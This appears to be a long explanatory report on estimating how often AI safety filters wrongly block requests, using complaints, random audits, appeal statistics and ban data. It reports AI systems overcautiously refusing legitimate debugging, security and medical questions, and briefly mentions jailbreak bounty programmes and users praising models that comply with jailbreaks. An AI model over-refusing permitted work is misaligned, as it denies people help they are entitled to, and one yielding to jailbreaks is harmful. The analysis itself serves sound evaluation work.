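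A stricter filter also blocks more requests, which explains the timing better. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April with safeguards that automatically blocked both prohibited and high-risk cybersecurity requests. PiunikaWeb had reported on 6 April that new protections were already stopping legitimate security work, so April's total reflects at least two changes. If a filter becomes stricter and blocks four times as many requests, complaints will quadruple even if the share of wrongful blocks stays the same.

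Publicity makes people more willing to report blocks. In April, Claude Code had problems unrelated to filters. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about poor answers to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April, including a lower default for how long the model thinks and a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning. A programmer who is already on GitHub to complain about forgetfulness is more likely to mention a block as well, and press coverage reminds other people that they can complain, and where. The number of reports could also multiply overnight, with no change in the filter, if a developer added a one-click report button to every block notice.

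The number of issues also depends on how people report blocks. One April complaint described more than 40 blocks in four sessions, on work that included a psychology book and a web app, but it counts as one issue. Ten people who each open an issue about the same fault add ten to the count, but if they all comment on an existing issue, the count doesn't change.

Complaints can also rise because the rules changed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* that developers were objecting to a blanket rule that covered even work commissioned by clients. A hundred such complaints could show that the rule is unpopular or badly designed, but not that a filter had misapplied it.

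Chance alone probably doesn't explain the jump from eight complaints to 30, and the timing suggests the new safeguards contributed, so Anthropic likely blocked more people by mistake in April than in March. But nobody outside the company knows how many blocks there were, so we can't tell from a few dozen complaints whether a larger share of blocks were wrong, and we can learn very little about the size of the problem.

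### One-sided feedback

Reports contain even less information about harmful requests that the filter wrongly lets through. A patient who can't get an explanation of a lab result has a reason to complain, but someone who gets working ransomware doesn't, and the victims usually won't know that a language model helped. Complaints therefore push AI safety filters towards permissiveness. Complaints about email spam filters have the opposite effect, because recipients can see and report spam that gets through, but few people search their junk folder for real mail.

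The invented filter from earlier processes a million requests and blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones, along with about 500 harmless ones. If 2% of wrongly blocked users complain, the developer receives about ten justified complaints. Suppose the developer raises the blocking threshold until justified complaints fall to four. The filter now blocks about 200 harmless requests, but it might catch only 80 of the harmful ones, missing 20 instead of five. Nobody reports the extra 15, so a developer who looked only at complaints would count the change as an improvement. Each further increase would also look like an improvement, until the filter blocked nothing.

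Some people do report misses, usually because it is their job or because someone pays them. Researchers at Amazon found the technique that led Anthropic to retrain Fable 5's filter. Sharma and colleagues report paying $95,000 to outsiders who tried to break their prototype, and another $55,000 in a public demonstration of the improved system in February 2025. Such programmes show how hard a filter is to defeat, but not how many harmful requests get past it in ordinary use. They are still a useful counterweight to reports that favour loosening the filter, because they give the developer a reason to tighten it.

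Statisticians call a close relative of this difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains it with decisions about bail. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, which makes them a poor basis for judging whether an algorithm would decide better than the judge.

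*Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) studies a version of this problem in which an algorithm learns as it goes. The name refers to an apple sorter who can find out how good an apple is only by tasting it. A later paper, also called *Apple Tasting* (2024), defines the problem formally. The algorithm predicts 1 or 0 for each case and receives the correct answer only when it predicts 1. If it wrongly predicts 0 for a whole class of cases, it receives no feedback to correct the mistake, so it must sometimes predict 1 just to get the answer.

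For a safety filter, a block corresponds to predicting 1, because a blocked user may complain and an allowed one won't. The analogy is loose, because tasting an apple always reveals its quality, whereas a block reveals something only if the user reports it, which perhaps one in 50 will do, or if someone reviews it. The missing information is also easier to recover than in the bail example. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but a developer that stores allowed requests can have someone read them. Reading them costs money and intrudes on privacy, and the text may not show the user's purpose, but a reader can often tell whether the filter should have acted.

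The remedy also changes. The nearest equivalent to tasting an unpromising apple is to read a random sample of the requests the filter allowed. Blocking random harmless-looking requests to see who complained would be pointless, because an attacker can complain as convincingly as anyone else.

### Random audits of blocks

The developer can estimate q without the reports by running a random audit, in which reviewers judge whether each block in a random sample was wrongful. Every block is equally likely to be selected, whether or not anyone complained, so users' willingness to report doesn't affect the result. If reviewers find 84 wrongful blocks among 400, the estimate of q is 21%, with a standard error of √(0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 400), or about 2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 17% to 25%. One such audit would distinguish Filter A from Filter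 B, which reports alone can't do, however many there are.

Reviewing 400 blocks at five minutes each takes only about 33 hours. The width of the interval depends on how many blocks the reviewers read and very little on how many the filter made, so a sample of 400 is about as informative for ten million blocks as for 10,000. Halving the width requires four times as many reviewed blocks, or 1,600. Reviewers can also record which wrongful blocks were rule errors and which lay in the safety margin, so the same audit gives the developer both figures.

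Random selection doesn't correct reviewers' mistakes, and the sample would leave out customers with zero data retention. The result would apply to those customers only if the filter treated their work much like everyone else's.

### Weighting reports by the chance of reporting

After an audit, the developer can estimate how often wrongly blocked users report. Suppose Filter A's developer has found that 21% of the filter's 10,000 blocks, or about 2,100, were wrongful. Users sent 40 justified reports about those blocks, so about 1.9% of wrongly blocked users reported, and each justified report represents about 52 wrongful blocks. Counting each report as one divided by its probability of arriving is called inverse probability weighting. If 60 justified reports come in the next month, from another 10,000 blocks, the weighted estimate is about 3,150 wrongful blocks, and the wrongful share, q,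 appears to have risen to about 32%.

That estimate assumes that the reporting rate hasn't changed. If a news story had raised it from 1.9% to 2.9%, the developer would also have received about 60 reports, from the same 2,100 wrongful blocks as before. The weights are therefore least reliable when complaints surge, which is when a developer most wants to know how the filter is performing. In April 2026, a fresh audit would have been better than relying on the weights from March.

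Weighting reports separately for different groups, such as programmers and patients, reduces the error if the groups report at different rates. But no weight can recover blocks that nobody can report, such as those from Fable 5's original hidden limits on AI research, because zero times any weight is zero. More broadly, according to the abstract of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, the standard adjustments for a biased sample often fail under selective labels even when the records contain every relevant fact.

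### Finding errors with reports and sizing them with audits

Reports are much better evidence of what kinds of mistake a filter makes than of how many. When users first complained about Claude Code's answers in early 2026, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the faults at first. Anthropic later said it was able to find and fix them because people had used /feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Those faults had nothing to do with safety filters, but a developer's tests could just as easily miss an unusual interaction between a filter and one user's tools.

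*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Language models that received users' feedback resolved 9% to 32% more problem cases than models without it, yet automated judges often preferred the answers produced without feedback. The paper speculates that users supply information the models lack. A developer that uses a language model to sort reports should therefore be wary of letting it discard those it rates as unconvincing.

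A developer can combine user reports with audits. Suppose Filter A's developer sorts the 40 justified reports by type and does the same with the 84 wrongful blocks from its audit.

| Type of wrongful block (invented figures) | Justified reports | Found in audit of 400 blocks | Estimated total in 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 30 | 20 | 500 |
| Questions about lab results | 6 | 44 | 1,100 |
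| Other | 4 | 20 | 500 |

Questions about lab results account for more than half of the wrongful blocks found in the audit, but three-quarters of the user reports are about debugging. Programmers have a feedback command and are used to filing bugs, while most patients give up without reporting the block. An engineering team that worked through the reports in order of frequency would therefore start with debugging instead of lab results.

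For rarer errors, the developer can use two-phase sampling. It first sorts all the blocks cheaply and then has people adjudicate a random part of each group. Suppose that a few winemakers report blocks on questions about sulphur dioxide, a common wine preservative that is toxic to breathe. An automated search finds 200 similar requests among the 10,000 blocks. A plain random audit of 400 would include only about eight of them, too few to measure the problem well. So reviewers adjudicate 100 of the 200 similar blocks and 300 of the other 9,800. If they find 90 wrongful blocks in the winemaking group and 60 in the rest, the developer can combine the results according to each group's share of all blocks:

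q = 0.02 × (90 ÷ 100) + 0.98 × (60 ÷ 300) = 21.4%

Pooling the results would give 150 wrongful blocks out of 400, or 37.5%, which is misleading because the sample deliberately overrepresented winemakers. The correct estimate again uses weighting, but here the developer chose the sampling probabilities itself, one in two for the winemaking group and about one in 33 for the rest, so it doesn't have to guess how likely a winemaker is to complain. The reports only suggested where to look, so even biased or dishonest reports can waste reviewers' time but can't distort the estimate.

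### Why rare errors need large samples

Before a filter goes live there are no real blocks to audit, so the developer has to run it on a sample of traffic. If the filter blocks about 0.05% of requests, samples of 5,000 will contain an average of 2.5 blocks, and about one sample in 12 will contain none. To estimate the rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the developer needs about 96 blocks, which takes about 190,000 requests.

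Comparing two systems can be even harder. For example, the 0.38-point rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 conversations was not statistically significant. Suppose the model alone had refused 75 of the conversations (1.5%) and the filtered system 94. If the two figures came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.26 points and the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to +0.9 points. The result would be compatible with no rise, or with one more than twice the size observed. A rise that isn't statistically significant can still matter, because on a service with ten million conversations a day, 0.38 points would mean 38,000 extra refusals daily.

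With the same assumed starting rate of 1.5%, a developer would need about 18,000 conversations per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 0.38 percentage points. Detecting a rise of 0.05 points, which is about eight times smaller, would take about 940,000, or roughly 50 times as many, because the required sample grows roughly with the square of the precision.

Running both systems on the same conversations can make the comparison much more efficient. Sharma and colleagues calculated their error bars with the usual formula for a single proportion, which ignores any such pairing. If they used the same 5,000 conversations for both systems, as seems likely, counting the conversations whose outcome changed would have been more informative. If the filter added 19 refusals and removed none, the increase would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If 60 refusals appeared and 41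 disappeared, which is possible because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the same net increase would fall just short of statistical significance.

A random sample also contains few conversations on the subjects where the filter is most likely to fail. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. If one conversation in 100 concerns chemistry, a sample of 5,000 includes only about 50 of them, so a developer who wants to know how often the filter wrongly blocks chemists has to sample their conversations separately.

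A shadow deployment on the scale of the one Cunningham and colleagues ran makes a block rate of 0.05% easy to measure, and an audit of the flagged requests can then separate the wrongful blocks from the correct ones. If 21% of the blocks were wrongful, as in the invented audit, the filter would wrongly block 0.05% × 21%, or about 0.01%, of all requests. Reviewers would need to read only 400 flagged requests to reach that estimate. To find the same 84 wrongful blocks in random traffic, they would have to read about 800,000 requests.

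There is no such shortcut for finding harmful requests that get through. In the invented example, the filter allowed about 999,400 of a million requests, and five of those were harmful. Someone who read 100,000 of the allowed requests at random would find 0.5 harmful ones on average. Developers therefore have to concentrate on allowed requests that look suspicious, such as those that scored just below the threshold or that a different classifier flagged. They can use two-phase sampling here too, by adding a small random sample of the rest, but that sample will almost never include a harmful request that every classifier scored low.

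## What appeals on social media and account bans show

Social media companies have handled contested decisions for years, and they publish how many users appeal and how many win. Anthropic offers no appeal against a single blocked request, but it publishes similar counts for the accounts it bans. The overturn rate, the share of decided appeals in which a reviewer reverses the original decision, can differ from the rate at which a company makes mistakes because appeals have the same selection bias as other voluntary complaints. The overturn rate also depends on what evidence reviewers receive and how the company counts cases that nobody answers.

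### How an appeal runs

A dispute usually starts when a platform removes a post, suspends an account or declines to remove something a user reported. The platform notifies the person affected and gives a reason. That person can complain, and the platform reviews its decision. Users in the EU can take the dispute to an independent body if they are still dissatisfied, and can go to court at any time.

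The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's main law on online platforms, makes these steps mandatory. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to run a free internal complaint system that stays open for at least six months after a decision. If a complaint shows that the measure wasn't warranted, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. It must explain each decision to the user and mention the outside bodies. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, so a platform can't leave them entirely to software.

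The requirement for human supervision matters because a review that relies on the same classifier score as the original decision will usually repeat any mistake. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on Facebook and Instagram, described one example in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). Meta's systems removed a video about a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, basing both decisions on a classifier score.

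Under Article 21, national regulators certify the outside bodies for up to five years, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Users can choose any body certified for their kind of dispute. They pay little or nothing, and the platform pays all the fees if it loses. The bodies have 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech telecoms regulator's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. Platforms must engage in good faith but don't have to obey the decision.

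CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, warned in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that bodies with uneven expertise might decide inconsistently. This concern is fair, since users can choose which body to use. But platforms have also struggled with their part of the process. The accounting firm KPMG found that content moderation duties, especially internal complaint handling, received the most negative opinions in the 2024/2025 audits under the Act.

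### Decisions won by default

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the fullest results from an outside body. The Dublin-based centre handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. It decides whether a platform followed its own policies, which it interprets with reference to human rights. A removal it overturns is therefore close to what a filter's developer would call a rule error. Users can't expect to win just by arguing that a rule is too strict.

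Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It issued 10,285 decisions. It upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases and overturned it in 1,714 after seeing the content. In the other 7,378, the centre found for the user by default because the platform didn't supply the content.

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
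|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Account suspended | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% | Roughly 5,000 |

Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those made after review. The 59% figure is better evidence of mistakes, because a default decision shows only that the platform didn't send the content. Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, told Courthouse News for *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* that platforms often blame "operational limitations". Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the other suspensions were right, and the 35% overturn rate may not apply to them, because the cases a platform documents may be unusual.

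Even the 59% combines cases where platforms were too lenient with cases where they were too strict. About three-quarters of the reviewed cases concerned content left up, so the average mostly reflects leniency. Three campaign groups that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of these cases and won 68% of them, which implies a success rate somewhat below 60% for everyone else. Experienced campaigners are probably better than others at picking posts that break the rules. Their success shows that platforms miss many such posts, but it can't be used to estimate the share of all reported posts that platforms misjudge.

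Under the platforms' rules on restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of 19 decisions to leave content up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave posts up. Among contested posts, platforms therefore seem to have been too strict about restricted goods and, more often than not, too lenient about hate speech. These appeals covered errors in both directions, but complaints about an AI filter can show only where it is too strict.

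YouTube also counts a copyright dispute as a win for the uploader if the claimant does not respond. Its Content ID system compares uploads with material registered by copyright holders. A match creates a claim, which lets the copyright holder block the video or take its advertising income. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of that year's claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes. Uploaders who challenged the rejection of a dispute won 75% of the time.

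But the claimant, not YouTube, responds to a dispute first. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders usually win because the claimant releases the claim or misses the deadline. Some of those claimants knew they were wrong, and others may have decided the video wasn't worth the trouble, so the 67% doesn't measure the share of disputed matches that were mistaken.

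Losing an appeal doesn't prove that the decision was right, either. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes how YouTube removed Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube rejected both of her appeals, which appeal statistics would count as two correct decisions. The company that had claimed the song withdrew its claim within minutes of a reporter emailing it.

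### What counts as an appeal

The overturn rate also depends on which appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, separates appeals from people whose posts or accounts it acted against from those of people who had reported someone else. Its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) shows that from July to December 2025 it approved 3,488 appeals from affected users, rejected 3,935 and set aside 865 duplicates. The overturn rate for affected users was 42% of all appeals received, or 47% excluding duplicates.

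Automattic classed 144 of the 153 appeals from reporters as invalid because they didn't contest an earlier decision. For example, some people had used the form to report new content. Automattic rejected eight of the remaining nine appeals and approved one. The success rate was therefore 0.7% if the invalid submissions are counted and 11% if they aren't, but neither rate is reliable because each is based on a single approval.

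An AI developer would face the same choice. People might use a "this block was a mistake" button to complain about a slow answer, or about a refusal that came from the model rather than the filter. If the developer counts those submissions as rejected reports, its filter will look more accurate than it is. The developer should publish them as a separate category, as Automattic does.

### Overturn rates and audits compared

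Meta offers a rare chance to compare appeals with an audit. To measure the precision of its removals, it has people label samples of content in several languages. Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes, so it may have two people review a sample and a third break any tie. It first published global results in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). According to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta counted at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months.

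| | Removals that were wrong in Meta's audit (July–September 2025) | Removals that Appeals Centre Europe overturned after review (April 2025–March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Under 10% | 55% |
| Instagram | Under 13% | 47% |

The overturn rate is several times the audited error rate on both services. The service with the higher overturn rate has the lower audited error rate, though the eight-point gap between the two overturn rates could be due to chance. Someone who takes a removed post to the centre in Dublin probably has a better case than the average user, and the centre may read Meta's rules more generously than Meta's labellers do.

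The two measures also cover different mixes of content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta removed 366 million pieces of spam in early 2025 and acted on 3.4 million Facebook posts for hateful content. Spam probably dominates the audit, and few spammers will appeal to an outside body. The centre's disputes over removed posts most often involved nudity, hate speech and restricted goods, where context matters more. Meta's decisions could be over 90% correct overall and still be wrong about half the time on some subjects.

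Meta's headline figure is that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. This is less informative than its precision, the share of removals that were correct, because most of those hundreds of billions of items were never candidates for removal. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta gave the same "less than 0.1%" for the last quarter of 2025 while reporting that the number of false positives had more than doubled.

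A fall in successful appeals can be just as hard to interpret. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and rely less on automated enforcement. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) then reported that users appealed less content and Meta restored less. It also claimed a 50% reduction in enforcement mistakes in the United States. Social Media Today pointed out that automated detection of bullying and harassment had fallen by 12%, and that fewer mistakes could reflect less enforcement. Meta does seem to have made fewer wrongful removals, but restoration figures don't measure how much harmful content it allowed in exchange.

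### Using reversals to correct the system

When a platform restores a post, it can help many users besides the one who posted it by finding out why its system removed the post. Platforms publish much less about these investigations than about restored posts, and the best-documented examples come from the Oversight Board's cases.

In one Oversight Board case, Meta reversed wrongful removals without fixing the error that caused them. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have already judged, and its systems automatically remove new copies of those marked as violations. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of these banks. Meta's systems then removed it across the platform, and 215 users appealed. Meta restored the cartoon in 98% of those cases but left it in the bank, so the removals continued until the Board took up the case. The Board argued that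 such a high overturn rate should have triggered a review.

The Board's argument is sound even though appeals are a biased sample, because all 215 appeals concerned the same image. If the cartoon was allowed, nearly every removal was wrong, including those nobody appealed, except any where a caption changed the cartoon's meaning. Appeals about different posts don't support that inference. About four users lost their appeals, which gives some idea of how often Meta's reviewers got an easy case wrong.

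A case about breast cancer led to a better result. Instagram's nudity classifier removed a post that showed symptoms of the disease, although Meta's rules allow nudity for medical purposes and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. The Board asked Meta to improve its detection of text in images, and Meta introduced an improvement in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent to human reviewers 2,500 posts that Instagram would previously have removed. The case had led Meta to a feature that the classifier was missing, and the fix also applied to posts that no one had complained about.

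The Board also asked Meta to let people explain themselves when they appeal. Meta added an option to say, for example, that a post was a joke or was meant to raise awareness. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals over hate speech removals, and about 80% of the users provided context. One in three of them said the post was a joke, and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. These answers show which exceptions users think the system missed, though they don't prove the users right. A platform can also count them far more easily than millions of written explanations.

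According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, though it did not always agree with them. For the first time, the Board will also review how Meta disables accounts.

### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic bans accounts that it believes have broken its policies, and banned users can appeal. Anthropic (2025) reported its figures for late 2024 in February 2025, and the company published updates in August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last three columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

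| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals ÷ bans | Overturns ÷ appeals | Overturns ÷ bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

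These rates are approximate because a person banned in June may appeal in July and get an answer in August. In addition, Anthropic publishes the number of appeals it received but not the number it decided. If a quarter of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June 2026, the overturn rate for decided appeals would be about 14% instead of 10.6%.

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while overturns rose about 25-fold. The steady appeal rate is weak evidence about wrongful bans, because few appeals succeed. For every 1,000 bans, successful appeals rose from 1.2 to 3.7, while other appeals fell from about 35 to 31. Wrongful bans may have become three times as common, or wrongly banned people may have become three times as likely to appeal. Anthropic's reviewers may also have become more lenient, or cleared cases faster.

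More mistakes seem the most likely main cause, because a company that bans eight times as many accounts has probably begun to rely on broader or newer detection methods. But Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by the reason for the ban, and a single fault could account for much of the change. OpenAI had such a fault on 5 July 2026, when it wrongly suspended many accounts at once. A reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, suggested that one user's appeal might have been processed before the company introduced a broader fix. That user could have lost an appeal against a ban that OpenAI later recognised as part of the fault. A company that restores thousands of accounts in bulk may also not record any of them as successful appeals.

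Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in early 2026. But if unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans were wrong, or 10.6% of 11.4 million.

Neither number is an estimate of how many people Anthropic wrongly banned. Using 42,000 as the total assumes that everyone with a good case appealed and won. The true total could even be lower, because Anthropic may restore some accounts that it had good reason to ban, for instance after a user promises to stop. Using 1.2 million assumes that people who appeal are typical of everyone banned. Someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts may open new ones instead of appealing, in which case people who appeal would be innocent more often than average. But they could also be innocent less often, if honest users with free accounts switch to another chatbot while rule-breakers with paid subscriptions appeal because it's free.

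The total number of wrongful bans depends almost entirely on what share of wrongly banned people appeal. Assuming Anthropic decides every appeal correctly, 42,000 overturns would mean 84,000 wrongful bans if half of those people appealed, 420,000 if one in ten did, and 4.2 million if one in a hundred did. So 1.2 million isn't an upper limit, either. Anthropic could estimate the total with a random audit of the bans nobody appealed.

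### Appeals against blocked requests

It isn't clear how far European law gives people a right to appeal against a safety filter. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services it covers and says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. Neither document describes a way to appeal a single blocked request.

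An appeal over a blocked AI request would help the user much less than an appeal over a removed post. The author of a post still benefits if the platform restores it a month later. A programmer who hits a block during debugging can reword the request or switch models in seconds, and will have finished or abandoned the task long before anyone reviews the complaint. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision.

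YouTube's figures suggest that people appeal more often when they have more to lose. In over 90% of Content ID claims, the copyright holder chose to earn money from the video instead of removing it, and uploaders disputed 0.51% of all claims. They contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's web form, a rate about 19 times as high. Part of the difference is that the form attracts more false claims, but uploaders also have much more reason to object to losing a video than to losing its advertising income. Only 3% to 5% of people banned from Anthropic's service appeal, and the rate for a single blocked request is likely to be far lower.

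Blocked AI requests are also harder to preserve as evidence than removed posts. Other people may have seen a removed post, and the platform can usually keep a copy, whereas a blocked request is private and the developer may delete it within weeks. An outside body that took two months to review a case would often find the request gone and have to decide by default, as Appeals Centre Europe does with most suspended accounts.

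Developers would also have to decide what standard reviewers should apply. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the score at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza. It caught more violations but also removed many posts that broke no rule. This was much like widening a safety margin, but Meta's written rules hadn't changed, so a reviewer who checked one of those posts against the rules should have restored it. An AI developer that blocks borderline requests on purpose could instead tell its reviewers to uphold those blocks. Two companies with equally strict filters could then publish very different overturn rates, and the one whose reviewers upheld such blocks would look better.

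AI developers can use some of what the platforms learned. They can give users a few simple ways to explain a blocked request, as Meta did for hate speech. They can also group complaints by probable cause and investigate when reviewers keep reversing the same kind of block. Blocked requests are rarely identical, unlike copies of a cartoon, but they may share a trigger. Whatever blocked Mike Famulare's "Hello", for instance, probably affected other people with a similar setup. A developer that found the cause could fix those blocks without waiting for each user to complain.

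A full appeal makes more sense for decisions that keep affecting a known person, such as a ban, a seven-day loss of API access or a rejected application for trusted access. The user still benefits if the appeal succeeds several weeks later, and the developer has a specific decision to explain and a reason to keep the evidence.

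## Deciding whether a complaint is justified

Adjudication means reading a reported block and deciding whether it was a rule error, a block within the safety margin or a correct block. Anthropic and OpenAI explain on their help pages how to send a report, but not how a reviewer judges it. In a workable procedure, the reviewer removes duplicates, recovers the context, applies the written rules, asks what harm would follow if the user were lying, chooses an outcome, and records how sure they are.

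### From report to verdict

Suppose that in July 2026 a patient pasted blood test results into Claude Fable 5 and asked what a positive antibody result meant. The filter sent the question to a weaker model, and the patient complained, "I only want to understand my results."

The reviewer first checks for duplicates. Three complaints from the patient about the same block count as one case. If ten other patients reported similar questions, those are separate cases that may share a cause, so the reviewer links them but doesn't merge them, because the number of people affected matters.

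Next, the reviewer recovers the context, including anything else the filter read and the version of the rules in force at the time. The patient may have attached a laboratory report with a page on how the laboratory grew the virus, and that page may have triggered the filter. If the developer has deleted the exchange, the reviewer should be less confident in any verdict.

The third step is to apply the rules that were in force at the time of the block. In July, Anthropic was still deliberately blocking almost all biology, so the block was intended. When Anthropic narrowed the rules in August, it said users should now find it much easier to interpret lab results, so the same block in September would most likely be a rule error.

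The fourth step separates the two kinds of intended block. If the "patient" was lying and planning an attack, an explanation of an antibody test would not help them, since any medical textbook contains it. The July block therefore belongs in the safety margin. The block would have been correct if the answer had been dangerous to give to someone lying about being a patient.

The reviewer then records the verdict, their confidence in it and the reason for any doubt. If reviewers' confidence is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 verdicts given at 90% confidence will be wrong. The developer can send the least certain cases to a second reviewer.

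The case is different when a scientist asks how to grow a virus for a live vaccine and complains about the block, because legitimate research of this kind can look the same as the early stages of weapons work. Anthropic uses live vaccines to explain why biology is hard to filter, since their makers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Its other example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

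Anthropic still blocked virology after the August revision, so the rules called for this block. The company also judges that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The reviewer should therefore record the block as correct, and can be highly confident of this while believing that the scientist is probably honest. The scientist may still have a fair objection to the policy. The developer should count such objections to learn how many people need another route to the model.

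### What the user's word is worth

A user and a reviewer can both be sincere and careful and still misjudge whether a complaint is justified. The user usually doesn't know the rules the reviewer applies, and the reviewer can't check the user's purpose in making the request.

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the filter stopped the work. The engineer also objects that Claude won't help test whether published attack code would work against the product. The engineer treats these as a single complaint about an absurd policy, but a reviewer would have to judge them separately. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that users need no special permission to review code and patch known issues, so blocking the fix looks like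 a rule error. The same page lists validating exploits among the tasks that may need permission, so blocking the test of the attack code was probably intended. The post stresses that the engineer controls the product, but the reviewer can't see whether that is true.

How much the purpose matters depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the user's stated purpose is false, B the benefit of answering an honest user, and H the harm of answering a dishonest one. Answering does more good than harm on average if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, which means that

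p < B ÷ (B + H)

For the blood test, H might be a hundredth of B. Answering is then worthwhile unless the reviewer is more than 99% sure that the patient is lying, so there is no point in investigating. For the virology request, H might be 10,000 times B. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of a lie is below one in 10,001, so a reviewer who is 99% sure the scientist is honest should still refuse.

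A written explanation rarely moves p far enough to change that decision. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask for these methods is dishonest, and that 90% of the honest ones and 60% of the dishonest ones say they do vaccine research. Among those who say so, the dishonest share falls only to about one in 1,500. The statement is nearly always true, but it's weak evidence because a liar can type it as easily as a scientist. Some people do lie about this. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports five cases in which Anthropic found that users had tried to hide the purpose of biological research.

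A user's explanation matters most when the possible harm is moderate and a detail in the report can change the reviewer's decision. For example, a programmer who explains that a blocked script scans only the company's test server gives the reviewer something to look for in the code. Reviewers should treat such explanations as leads to check against the conversation.

### How noisy user feedback is

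Several studies of chatbot feedback, though none specifically about filter blocks, show that users' reactions can be a poor guide to what a developer wants to know. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied comments that users made during a conversation, such as "great job" or a request to try again. Their data came from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection of conversations in which people compare models. From each collection, they took 1,000 messages whose answers users then praised, 1,000 whose answers users criticised and 1,000 random messages, and scored them all with an automated toxicity tool.

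The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, many users who gave praise were trying to jailbreak the model and encouraging it to go further. A developer who took praise as a sign that the filter was right to allow a request would therefore sometimes count a request it should have blocked as correctly allowed.

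Refusals made up under 3% of responses in every group and were no more common before criticism than before praise. Most unhappy users were unhappy about a poor answer. A developer who searches ordinary conversations for complaints about blocks will have to discard a lot of unrelated criticism, which is a good reason to add a separate report button.

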